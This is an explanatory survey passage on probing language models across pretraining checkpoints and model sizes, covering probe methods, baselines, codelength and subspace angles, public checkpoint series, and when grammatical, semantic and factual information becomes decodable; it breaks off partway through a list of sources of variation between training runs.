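# Probing Neural Networks Across Training Checkpoints and Model Sizes

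## What is measured when a probe is run at many checkpoints or model sizes?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use it to test whether that activity is enough to recover some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. Most probing studies look at one finished network. Others run the same probe on many copies of a network saved at different points in training, or on networks of many sizes, to find when in training, or at what size, a property becomes recoverable. Nearly all of these studies look at language models.

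A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one that also draws on other tokens in the text. These vectors are called activations. BERT-Base, a model from 2018, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

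The layers' computations depend on the weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The weights start out random, and pretraining adjusts them over hundreds of thousands of training steps. In each step, the software feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the missing tokens, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. BERT and its relatives predict tokens blanked out at various points in a sentence, while GPT-type models always predict the next token. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume training after a crash, and most publish only the last one.

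### The procedure

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, applied probes in this way to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They pretrained it again from scratch so that they could save it at about 62 points over a million steps. Later studies have kept the outline:

1. Freeze one checkpoint, so that none of its weights change from here on.
2. Run labelled text through it and store the activations. For part of speech, the labels come from a corpus in which every word already carries a tag such as "noun" or "verb".
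3. Train a probe to predict the label from the stored vector alone.
4. Score the probe on text that played no part in its training.
5. Load the next checkpoint, or the next size of model, and repeat with a fresh probe and the same text.
6. Plot the scores against training steps, tokens or model size.

The probe is usually linear. For a task with c classes and activation vectors of d numbers, it has d × c weights. For each class, it multiplies each number in the vector by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, then picks the class with the largest sum. It can succeed only if flat boundaries separate the classes in the space of activations.

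A probing study must also choose which layers to read. Liu and colleagues let the probe mix all of them, as did Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) in *Subspace Chronicles*, which probed BERT models. The probe in *Subspace Chronicles* learns one extra weight per layer and reads the weighted sum. The weights also give the probe's centre of gravity, the average depth from which it draws its information. This is the sum of i × α<sub>i</sub>, where α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of layer i. The study covered nine properties at 290 checkpoints, which took 2,610 probes.

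A behavioural test trains no classifier and uses only the model's outputs. One such test leaves a blank after "Barack Obama was born in" and checks whether the model's top prediction is "Honolulu". Another checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "These casseroles disgust Kayla" than to the same sentence with "disgusts". Liu and colleagues used both methods and called both "probes", but the word is more useful if it means only the trained classifier. The two methods can give different results. A probe learns from its own labelled examples, so it may pick up a distinction that has no effect on the model's output. A model can also fail a behavioural test just because of how the question is worded.

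### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. If 5 words in 100 belong to a name, a probe that labels every word "not a name" is 95% accurate. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision (P), the share of the probe's positive labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it labels positive. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe in the example scores 0 on names and about 0.97 on everything else, for a macro-F1 of 0.49.

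AUROC suits a two-class probe that outputs a score rather than a class label. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, makes improvements easier to see when AUROC is close to 1, since a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error.

None of these numbers means much alone. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed BERT at step 0, when its weights were still random, and got a macro-F1 above 60% for both part of speech and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). A random network has learned nothing about language, but the same word always enters it as the same random vector, so a probe with enough labelled examples can store which tag goes with each vector. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so the probe can get many tags right this way.

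For this reason Liu and colleagues treated all their scores as relative and compared them with four reference points: random guessing, a linear classifier on a fixed random vector for each word, the same classifier on GloVe (an older set of word vectors that ignore context), and the original RoBERTa, to check that their own pretraining had worked. The classifiers on word vectors approximate what later studies call the lexical floor, the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the words.

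The untrained network's score also affects estimates of when a property is learned. These estimates often use the property's onset, the first checkpoint at which the probe passes some threshold. Liu and colleagues used thresholds of 90, 95 and 97% of the best score over the whole run. If the probe scores 0.60 at step 0 and 0.90 at its best, the 90% threshold is 0.81, which the curve reaches after only 70% of its rise.

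### Information that is present and information that is easy to extract

The high scores of untrained networks expose an ambiguity in the word "encoded". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, brought it out with a short proof. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R the activations. What the activations reveal about the label is the mutual information

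$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

that is, the uncertainty about the label in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once one has the activations. The activations are a fixed function of the sentence. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no function of S can carry more information about T than S itself does, so I(T;R) cannot exceed I(T;S). And because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so nothing gets lost either. The two quantities are equal. BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

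The proof does not depend on training, so it applies to the random network at step 0 and to every later checkpoint, as long as distinct inputs keep distinct vectors. If "encoded" means "present", the curve over checkpoints is therefore flat. In this sense, even an untrained network contains the information that Lyon is in France, because the name "Lyon" determines the country and a large enough lookup table on top of the random vectors would return it.

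Information can become easier to extract across checkpoints or model sizes, so that a simpler probe or fewer labelled examples are enough. For example, a trained network may have placed French cities near one another, so that a probe trained on Paris and Marseille correctly identifies Lyon as French without having seen it in training, which a lookup table could not do.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone estimating mutual information should use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one only gives a looser lower bound. Most probing researchers do not follow this advice. Pimentel and colleagues also doubted that probing for presence made sense, and urged the field to define ease of extraction properly. Their own experiment shows why a definition was needed. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven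 languages. The theorem implies that BERT's representations contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's. In Turkish, however, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the probe on fastText left 0.23. The information cannot have been missing from BERT, so the probe must have failed to learn to extract it from the 38,000 training words.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), a follow-up, replaced mutual information with a version for an observer who has only limited data. Processing can increase this quantity, because it does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a network can meaningfully be said to add information. Checkpoint studies measure ease of extraction in this sense, explicitly or not, and a deliberately weak probe is the right tool for them. Following the advice to use the strongest possible probe,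 with unlimited data, would give the same result at every checkpoint.

### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that puts a number on ease. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps her. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits: about 0.01 bits if p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits if p is 0.01. But Bob needs the probe too, so its cost goes on the bill. The total is the codelength:

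$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

Here x is an activation vector, y its label and θ the probe's weights. Training gives a distribution β over the weights instead of a single set of values. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the prior γ, a distribution that favours weights of zero. The first term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is how far β departs from γ, in bits. Training minimises the sum, so a probe that needs to memorise a big table of words is penalised through the second term.

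Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and compared it with a copy whose weights were random everywhere above the word vectors. For part of speech at the first layer above those vectors, the probe was 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one, a small gap. The codelengths were 209 kilobits for the trained network and 273 for the random one. Sending the labels without a probe would take 54 times as many bits as with the trained network and 41 times as many as with the random one.

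A second experiment showed a more serious problem with accuracy. Each word type was given a random tag, and a probe was trained to predict the tag from the word vectors. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a longer codelength (267 kilobits against 163). Codelength was also more stable, since changing the probe's random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of two layers but left their codelengths well apart. This stability is important for checkpoint curves, where neighbouring points often differ by a fraction of a percent.

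The codelength ratio divides the codelength at a checkpoint by the codelength on the untrained network. It starts at 100% and falls as the property becomes more regular in the activations. The ratio also depends on how the codelength is estimated. Voita and Titov describe a second method, an online code, in which Alice sends the labels in growing blocks and both parties retrain the probe after each block. It is easier to implement and ranks the networks in the same order. But in the same ELMo comparison it gives 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, a ratio of 65%, while the formula above gives 77%, so ratios from the two methods can't be compared on the same plot.

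### Subspace angles

A probe's score can stay flat while the directions that it reads keep moving. To catch this, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes themselves. Each column of a linear probe's weight table is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns span a subspace. The comparison of probe A with probe B goes as follows:

- Replace each table with an orthonormal basis of its subspace, Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub>: unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the same space. This discards differences of mere scaling.
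- Multiply them, M = Q<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup>Q<sub>B</sub>, and take the singular values of M, which lie between 0 and 1.
- Take the arccosine of each singular value.

The results are angles from 0°, where the probes share that direction, to 90°, where their directions are perpendicular. If each probe has only one direction, the result is the ordinary angle between two lines. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random lines meet at about 88°, so unrelated probes would give an angle near 90°.

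Müller-Eberstein and colleagues still measured angles of 5 to 20° between probes at consecutive checkpoints late in training, for properties whose F1 had almost stopped changing. The angle depends on how much training separates the two checkpoints, so if the spacing widens partway through a series, the angles before and after that point are not directly comparable. Angles also can't be measured between models of different widths, because both probes must read vectors of the same length. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three measures (macro-F1, codelength ratio and angles) to GPT-type models in a suite of fifty training runs.

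### The public checkpoint series

Probing a model over the course of training requires saved checkpoints, and few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model just to get them. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT-Base models from separate runs, with intermediate checkpoints for five of them. They mainly wanted to know how far findings about BERT depend on the particular run.

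Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, designed a suite of models for comparing both checkpoints and sizes. Models of all eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so at any given step they have processed identical data, which makes a curve over model size interpretable. Biderman and colleagues advise excluding the word-vector tables when counting a model's size, because these tables dominate small models. The "70M" model has only 19 million other weights. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, noted that training on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia did, no longer resembled current practice, and released Amber, trained on more than a trillion. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, released training data from which anyone can reconstruct each batch. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the release to every stage of development, including fine-tuning.

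| Series | Models | Text per run | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 2 million steps | 28 in each of 5 runs: every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 |
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | 300B tokens | 154: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 1.26T tokens | 360, or about one per 3.5B tokens |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | at least 2T tokens | hundreds |
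| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | about 4T tokens (7B, main stage) | 7B: from 1B tokens on; 1B: an extra early series, every 1,000 steps to 36,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | about 5.9T tokens (7B, main stage) | 7B: about every 4B tokens |

Training steps are an unreliable unit for comparing models across these series. According to the conversion table in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), 8.4 billion tokens correspond to step 2,000 of the 7B Olmo 3 and step 1,000 of the 32B, because the larger model takes in twice as much text per step. Reported token counts can also be wrong. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) puts the end of the 7B model's main stage at about 10 trillion tokens, but 1.41 million steps at 4.2 million tokens each come to 5.9 trillion, which is also the figure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

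The placement of checkpoints matters more than their number. The first trained MultiBERTs checkpoint comes at step 20,000, 1% of the way through training, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that for many properties it already held close to the final amount of information. A measured onset cannot be earlier than the first saved checkpoint that passes the threshold, so the official checkpoints could show only that these properties emerged some time before step 20,000. They therefore retrained from the five original random initialisations, saving 29 more checkpoints for each up to step 20,000. The original training text was not public, so they assembled a similar corpus and continued training to step 40,000 to confirm that the new curves joined the old ones. Most of the rise in F1 occurred between steps 1,000 and 10,000, before the first official checkpoint.

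Recent studies space their checkpoints roughly logarithmically, so that each interval multiplies the amount of training by a similar factor. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples the 7B Olmo 3 at steps that double from 1,000 to 1,024,000. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of the 7B OLMo 2, spaced evenly on a log scale between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* takes nine of its 17 Olmo 3 checkpoints from the first 84 billion tokens, less than 2% of the run. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses fewer checkpoints per model, with six main-stage checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 and five of the 32B, but adds the versions after successive stages of fine-tuning, so it varies training time, size and fine-tuning within one study.

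However a study samples checkpoints, it can only use those the developers released. Apertus-8B, another fully open model, has checkpoints about every 210 billion tokens over a run of 15 trillion. A Pythia model would be 70% of the way through its training by the first of these. Pythia's checkpoints also start unusually early, after a single step, or 2 million tokens, whereas the first one available for the 7B OLMo 2 comes after a billion.

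## In what order do linguistic, semantic and factual information become decodable?

Grammar usually becomes decodable within a small early fraction of pretraining, while knowledge of particular people and things keeps growing until late in the run. Most of the evidence comes from studies of BERT and related models between 2020 and 2023. The timing is less clear for semantic properties, which researchers have found becoming decodable after grammatical ones, at the same time and, in one recent case, before them.

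### Five sets of tests on RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues ran five published test packages on their RoBERTa checkpoints. They saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps and more often during the first 12,800. The million steps took the model through 46 billion tokens of text a little under three times. The packages were:

- LKT, which trains linear probes on word-level labels such as part of speech, the type of a name, or the grammatical links between words.
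- BLiMP, which presents pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and checks which one the model scores higher.
- LAMA, which blanks out a word in a statement of fact or common sense and checks the model's top guess. One item asks what you can use to bathe a dog (shampoo).
- CAT, which checks whether the model scores sensible sentences above absurd ones, such as money buying cars over money buying stars.
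- oLMpics, which tests simple reasoning by offering the model two to five words for a blank, for example to say which of three people with given ages is the oldest.

Only LKT trains a probe. The findings on facts, common sense and reasoning therefore concern the model's outputs and are only indirect evidence about what a probe could decode from its activations.

The average LKT score reached 97% of its best value within the first 20% of training. BLiMP took 36% of training to reach 97% of its best, although three of its grammar tests (irregular verb forms, and the agreement of a noun with its verb or its determiner) were about as fast as the LKT probes or faster. Most factual and commonsense tests took more than half of training, and their curves were much less regular. Scores improved slowly but steadily on questions from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles,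 and ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations. RoBERTa barely learned the Google-RE questions, which ask for details such as a year of birth, and its scores on two of the commonsense tests fluctuated or fell.

RoBERTa showed no learning on most of the reasoning tests. Its accuracy stayed near random guessing when it had to say which of two objects was larger. On a test of whether something is always, sometimes or never true (does a chicken have horns?), its best score came at step 0. It made some progress at naming the category that two things share, such as a ferry and a floatplane. RoBERTa-Base has only 125 million parameters, so these failures don't establish a limit for the far larger models that came later.

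The comparison slightly overstates how far factual knowledge lags behind grammar. Liu and colleagues describe the 20% figure as the time needed for 97% of the improvement, but they measure 97% of the maximum score, counted from zero. A part-of-speech probe that starts at 0.60 and peaks at 0.95 therefore passes after about 92% of its rise. A fill-in-the-blank test has to complete about 97% of its rise, because it starts near zero: an untrained network almost never picks the right word out of tens of thousands. If the probe's curve approaches its ceiling exponentially, requiring 97% of its rise would move the 20% figure to about 28%, which still leaves a wide gap. The BLiMP result supports the same order, because RoBERTa did well on BLiMP sooner than on the factual tests, and both rely on the model's outputs.

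Liu and colleagues then repeated the pretraining on other text to see whether the order depended on their corpus. They did three runs, one each on 12 GB of Wikipedia, news and stories. Grammar came before facts in all three. The kind of text mattered most for facts, which the model learned very slowly from stories, perhaps because stories contain few of them. It mattered less for the LKT probes, probably because a probe also learns from its own labelled examples. The factual questions all came from Wikipedia, which gave the Wikipedia model an advantage. More surprisingly, the story model also did worst on most of the commonsense tests.

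One further run used 4 GB of Wikipedia, and another used a 36 GB mixture of all three sources. The model trained on the mixture learned fastest and had the best final scores in every category. Going from 4 to 12 GB of Wikipedia made little difference, even on questions about Wikipedia, and Liu and colleagues suggest that diversity of text matters more than quantity. The runs were equally long, so the 4 GB run made about three times as many passes over its text as the 12 GB run. The extra repetition may have made up for some of the missing text.

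### Nine properties in BERT

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues gave each of nine properties its own probe, which shows differences that an average over a test package hides. Almost all of the properties shared the steep rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By the end of that phase BERT had read 133 million tokens, or 0.5% of the full run. After it, the properties went separate ways:

| Property | What the probe predicts | Macro-F1 after the steep phase |
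|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word's grammatical class | above 90% of its final value by step 10,000 |
| Topic | which newsgroup a post comes from | above 90% of its final value by step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | a word's class by meaning | like part of speech, but noisier |
| Dependencies | a word's grammatical relation to another | slow climb, level at about step 100,000 |
| Coreference | which expressions refer to the same thing | slow climb, level at about step 100,000 |
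| Named entities | whether a word belongs to a name, and of what type | slow climb that continues past step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | whether a film review is favourable | second, smaller rise after step 100,000 |
| Inference | whether one sentence follows from another | second, smaller rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | which words answer a question | some gain after step 100,000, but mostly near the 50% baseline |

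Each probe takes the vector of one token as input, so it has to recover a property of the whole sentence, such as sentiment, even from the vector of a word like "the". It can do so only if the network has carried information to that vector from the words that indicate the answer. That may be why sentiment and inference gained again so late.

The codelengths kept changing for longer than the F1 scores. For part of speech, the codelength kept falling after step 10,000, by which point F1 had converged. For coreference, inference and question answering, the codelength improved throughout training while F1 gained little.

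When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues split the scores by class, they found that the late gains came mostly from open classes, the categories that keep gaining new members. The probes kept getting better at nouns, but they recognised determiners and pronouns, of which English has a small and nearly fixed stock, about as well at step 10,000 as at the end. Among names and similar expressions, scores for times and numbers levelled off early, while scores for persons and organisations rose much later, as did those for events and products to a lesser degree. Among grammatical relations, those involving function words settled early, those between nouns kept improving, and those between clauses settled only towards step 100,000. Modifiers gained again after that. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues propose a second learning phase, in which the network combines the grammar it already has with context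 from further away.

Recognising an unfamiliar name as a company takes some knowledge of the world, so the late gains on names are the closest these studies come to measuring factual knowledge with a trained probe. A probe trained on the facts themselves would be hard to interpret, because it could memorise them from its labelled examples.

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, found a similar order with a different method. They pretrained ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, and tested at many points in pretraining whether the original words could be reconstructed from the model's output vectors. ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives and nouns in that order, and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict blanked-out words in a similar order,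 but more slowly and less accurately.

### Layers and shared subspaces

The probes in *Subspace Chronicles* mix all layers, so they also show where in the network each property is easiest to read. Between steps 100 and 1,000, every property's centre of gravity dropped into the lower half of BERT, then moved back up until about step 10,000. Over the next several hundred thousand steps, topic moved down to the lower layers, part of speech and the other grammatical properties settled in the middle, and sentiment and inference moved up.

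This arrangement resembles the one Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 for a finished BERT, with simple grammar in the lower layers and more complex properties further up. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that it emerges quite late, long after the steepest gains in F1. The nine properties shared layers for a long stretch of training and specialised only later. The order of the layers in a finished model is therefore a poor guide to the order in which the model learned the properties.

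The properties also shared directions. The angle between two probes can compare different properties as well as different checkpoints, because it is computed from the probes' weights and doesn't require the same input sentences. Part of speech and dependencies occupied very similar subspaces. Coreference started out close to both, probably because a probe can resolve many cases just by detecting pronouns. Named entities overlapped with part of speech and semantic tags. Question answering and inference shared parts of their subspaces, as did sentiment later, while topic stayed more distinct.

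Traces of this pattern were present at step 0. The overlaps were strongest between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened towards the end as each property gained more of its own directions. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues infer, but didn't test, that training a model on several related tasks at once might help most early in training, although it is commonly done after pretraining.

### Findings that do not fit the order

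Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that probe scores for syntax and semantics rose together. They trained linear probes on the eighth layer of ALBERT at many points during a training run of a million steps. Two probes tested syntax (part of speech and phrase type), and two tested semantics (coreference and semantic roles, or who did what to whom). The syntactic scores stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, while the score for semantic roles peaked at around step 150,000 and then fell slightly. ALBERT's shared weights can't explain this, because they report that their findings generalise to BERT and to ELECTRA, which is trained on a different task.

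Their results on facts also differed from those of the later RoBERTa study. They tested seven kinds of relation, such as the capital of a country or the maker of a product, using fill-in-the-blank questions. Some scores stayed flat, others fluctuated widely, and the finished model did not always score best. They inferred that the model tends to forget what it read long ago. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of questions. The seven relations were a subset of T-REx, a question set on which RoBERTa's scores also levelled off quickly, while its scores on questions from SQuAD and ConceptNet kept improving.

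More recently, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* found the reverse order for syntax and meaning. In the 1B OLMo 2, sentiment became decodable at step 2,000 and syntax only at step 6,000. However, a classifier given only the words scored 0.80 on the sentiment data and 0.59 on the syntax data.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they use different tasks to measure "syntax" and "semantics". The semantic tasks for ALBERT were close to grammar. The subject of an English verb is usually the one who acts, so a probe for semantic roles can do well using grammatical relations alone, and in BERT the coreference probe initially used nearly the same directions as the grammatical probes. The sentiment task for OLMo 2 was close to a vocabulary test, since the two versions of a sentence differed in a single adjective. The sentiment probe for BERT had to use every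 token of a film review, and sentiment was among the tasks that improved late.

The timescale of a plot can also obscure the order. In BERT, part of speech converged by step 10,000 and coreference by about step 100,000, but both look like a jump at the left edge of a plot that covers a million steps. Chiang and colleagues judged their probes by the overall trend of the curves, which makes it easy to miss an order within the first tenth of the run.

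The amount of context a label depends on and the frequency of the words that carry it predict the order better than the division into linguistic levels does. Part of speech and topic depend mostly on the word itself, and both became decodable early in BERT, even though topic is a semantic property. Saphra and Lopez had found that topic came later than part of speech in an LSTM, an older type of network. Dependencies and coreference depend on neighbouring words, and they took longer. Names need little context, but most are rare, so they would be expected to come later. This interpretation is post hoc, and none of these studies varied context and frequency separately.

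### Frequency in the training text

The clearest evidence on frequency comes from models pretrained on different amounts of text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They also included the official RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies. They ran ten probing tasks on every model, rescaled the scores for each task so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, and then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task.

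The models made 90% of their gains on syntactic tasks with about 10 million words of training text. Scores on semantic tasks rose slightly later and were still increasing slowly after 100 million words. In the Winograd task, the probe has to use common sense to identify what a pronoun refers to, as with "it" in "The fish ate the worm because it was hungry". Scores on this task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, though Zhang and colleagues warn that these results are noisy.

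On BLiMP's behavioural grammar tests, the models needed more training data for some parts of grammar than for others. They learned agreement, as between a subject and its verb, almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions such as "Which bikes is John fixing?", where "which bikes" is the object of "fixing" but comes first, took up to 100 million. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to frequency and distance. Agreement often occurs several times in a sentence and usually links nearby words, while these question constructions are comparatively rare and link distant ones. Even the official RoBERTa failed on contrasts between quantifiers, such as "more than two" against "at least two".

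They tested common sense, not encyclopaedic facts, but the argument from frequency easily applies to those too. A text of 100 million words contains millions of examples of grammatical agreement but may mention a minor novelist's birthplace once or never. The results from the RoBERTa model trained on stories also suggest this.

The exact figures call for some caution, partly because Zhang and colleagues used small neural networks as probes instead of linear ones. In a pilot for the RoBERTa checkpoint study, Liu and colleagues found that such probes scored much higher than linear ones even on an untrained network, in some cases almost as high as on any checkpoint, which flattens the curve over training. Zhang and colleagues had also expected codelength to improve later than F1, because making a property easy to extract might take more training text than making it extractable at all, but the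 two curves were almost the same. They suspect that their setup failed to separate the two effects, since in most tasks the codelength of the labels changed much more than that of the probe.

The model sizes above don't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more training. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) held the text fixed. They trained RoBERTa for hundreds of passes on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, and probed checkpoints from the first 200 passes. One of their syntactic probes was a structural probe, which looks for a linear transformation of the word vectors under which the distance between two words matches their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree. The syntactic probes came close to their best scores after 30 to 60 passes, while scores for names and semantic roles kept improving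 after that.

The model saw no new text during this time, so the late gains came from more training on the same text. Zhang and colleagues cite results on Google's T5 models that also suggest the number of training steps can, within limits, matter more than the amount of distinct text. The semantic role score kept rising, whereas ALBERT's dipped after step 150,000, possibly because the ALBERT probes used only one layer, and a property can move to another layer without becoming harder to decode there.

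### A plateau before facts

Facts take long to learn partly because they are rare. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found another source of delay, a stretch of training in which the model makes no progress on individual facts.

The researchers wrote a program that generates fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a place of birth, a university and an employer. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, with wording drawn from a pool of templates. They trained a GPT-type model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on these biographies and tested it on wordings it had not yet seen for the person in question, so it could not rely on memorised sentences. Every sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so the model's loss on the value (the size of its prediction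 error) directly measures how well it has learned the person's attributes.

The baseline for the loss is the entropy of the distribution of birthplaces, which is the lowest loss a model can reach if it has learned how common each birthplace is but nothing about any individual. With 200 equally common birthplaces, this is log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits. A lower loss on people from the training data means that the model has learned something about them.

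The loss fell quickly to the baseline, stayed there, and then fell again as the model began to connect names with values. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This fits a statistical explanation. The model can't learn that a birthplace belongs to a name until the same person has appeared more than once, and with more people in the data, more text separates those appearances.

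The network does change during the plateau. Attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens, has to link the attribute value to the person's name. Until it does, the training signal from a wrong guess is spread over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name. To test this account, Zucchet and colleagues recorded a reference model's attention patterns at several checkpoints, then trained new models from scratch, forcing each to use one recorded pattern throughout. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute. The model can learn from those words which values are common, but not which person the text describes.

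In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the i-th person appear with a probability proportional to i<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 0 everyone is equally common, and with α = 1 the hundredth person appears a hundredth as often as the first. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau, regardless of the number of people. A few frequent names help the model develop the attention patterns it then uses for everyone else. After the plateau, however, the imbalance slows learning, because the rarest people take the longest to learn. Training on a subset of the people first and then switching to all of them avoided much of this trade-off, and the models ended up with more knowledge.

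As soon as the model started learning facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident but false predictions about people who were not in the data, though it was less confident about them than about those who were.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary pretraining. The people are invented, no fact can be inferred from another, and the researchers measured loss and did not train probes. They speculate that natural text produces similar plateaus, one for each skill that depends on a new circuit. Plateaus for different kinds of facts would then end at different times, so an average over many facts might show only a slow climb, roughly as the better-behaved factual tests on RoBERTa do.

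### Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo

The order has been hard to check on GPT-type models because the steep phase ends so early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues looked at the public checkpoints available in 2023 for several larger models and found that the probes had already converged at the first checkpoint.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* studies Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 without training probes. Its grammar test consists of 32 handwritten openings, each with a right and a wrong continuation. After "I love", for example, it compares the probability of "books." with that of "book.". Without the full stop, the probability of "book" could include correct continuations such as "book clubs".

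Pythia had started to favour the right forms by about 100 million tokens. Its preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, GPT-2's by about 10 billion, and Olmo 3's between 10 and 100 billion. Once their preferences had levelled off, Pythia and Olmo 3 gave the right form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one. Olmo 3's first trained checkpoint comes after 4.2 billion tokens, too late to show when its preference began.

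BERT's steep phase ended much earlier in tokens, at 133 million, but it took place over roughly the same range of training steps. A Pythia step covers 2.1 million tokens, so 1 to 10 billion tokens correspond to roughly 500 to 5,000 steps. The tests differ, so the match is loose, but it suggests that the number of weight updates limits the early learning of grammar more than the amount of text does.

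To track meaning, the study calculates the cosine similarity (a measure of whether two vectors point the same way) between each target word's vector at a checkpoint and its vector at the final checkpoint. In Pythia this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In Olmo 3 it levelled off at about 2 trillion. The study concludes that models acquire grammatical forms before meaning.

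This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The similarity measures how close a vector is to its final position and does not test whether the vector captures meaning. A network could represent a word's meaning well while its vectors were still rotating. In BERT, the directions that encode part of speech kept rotating long after the F1 score had flattened, so this kind of measure would make part of speech appear to be learned late too. The plateau also comes later in longer runs, about a third of the way through for both models (100 billion of 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3). Any measure of distance to the final checkpoint would tend to behave this way. The grammar test avoids this problem because it compares right with wrong at each checkpoint separately.

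Models learned tasks that require combining several words even later, if at all. In one, the model must find a word that goes with "rocking", "wheel" and "high" (the answer is "chair"). Pythia and Olmo 3 did poorly on these puzzles and tended to favour words that often occur near one of the clues or resemble it. OLMo 2 did somewhat better. The probability it gave "chair" rose during training, but "rock" remained more probable throughout.

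## Would another training run give the same result?

Many of the timings in the previous section come from a single pretraining run. The pretraining seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the text. A different seed gives a different network, even if the architecture, text and settings stay the same. Sellam and colleagues therefore distinguish an artifact, one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. A probe on one run tests the artifact, so a claim about the procedure, such as "BERT learns part of speech within 10,000 steps", needs either several runs or some evidence that runs are alike.

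### Three sources of variation

Repeating a probing experiment can change the result for three reasons:

- The pretraining seed changes the network, and with it every activation.
- The probe's own seed sets the probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The network stays the same.
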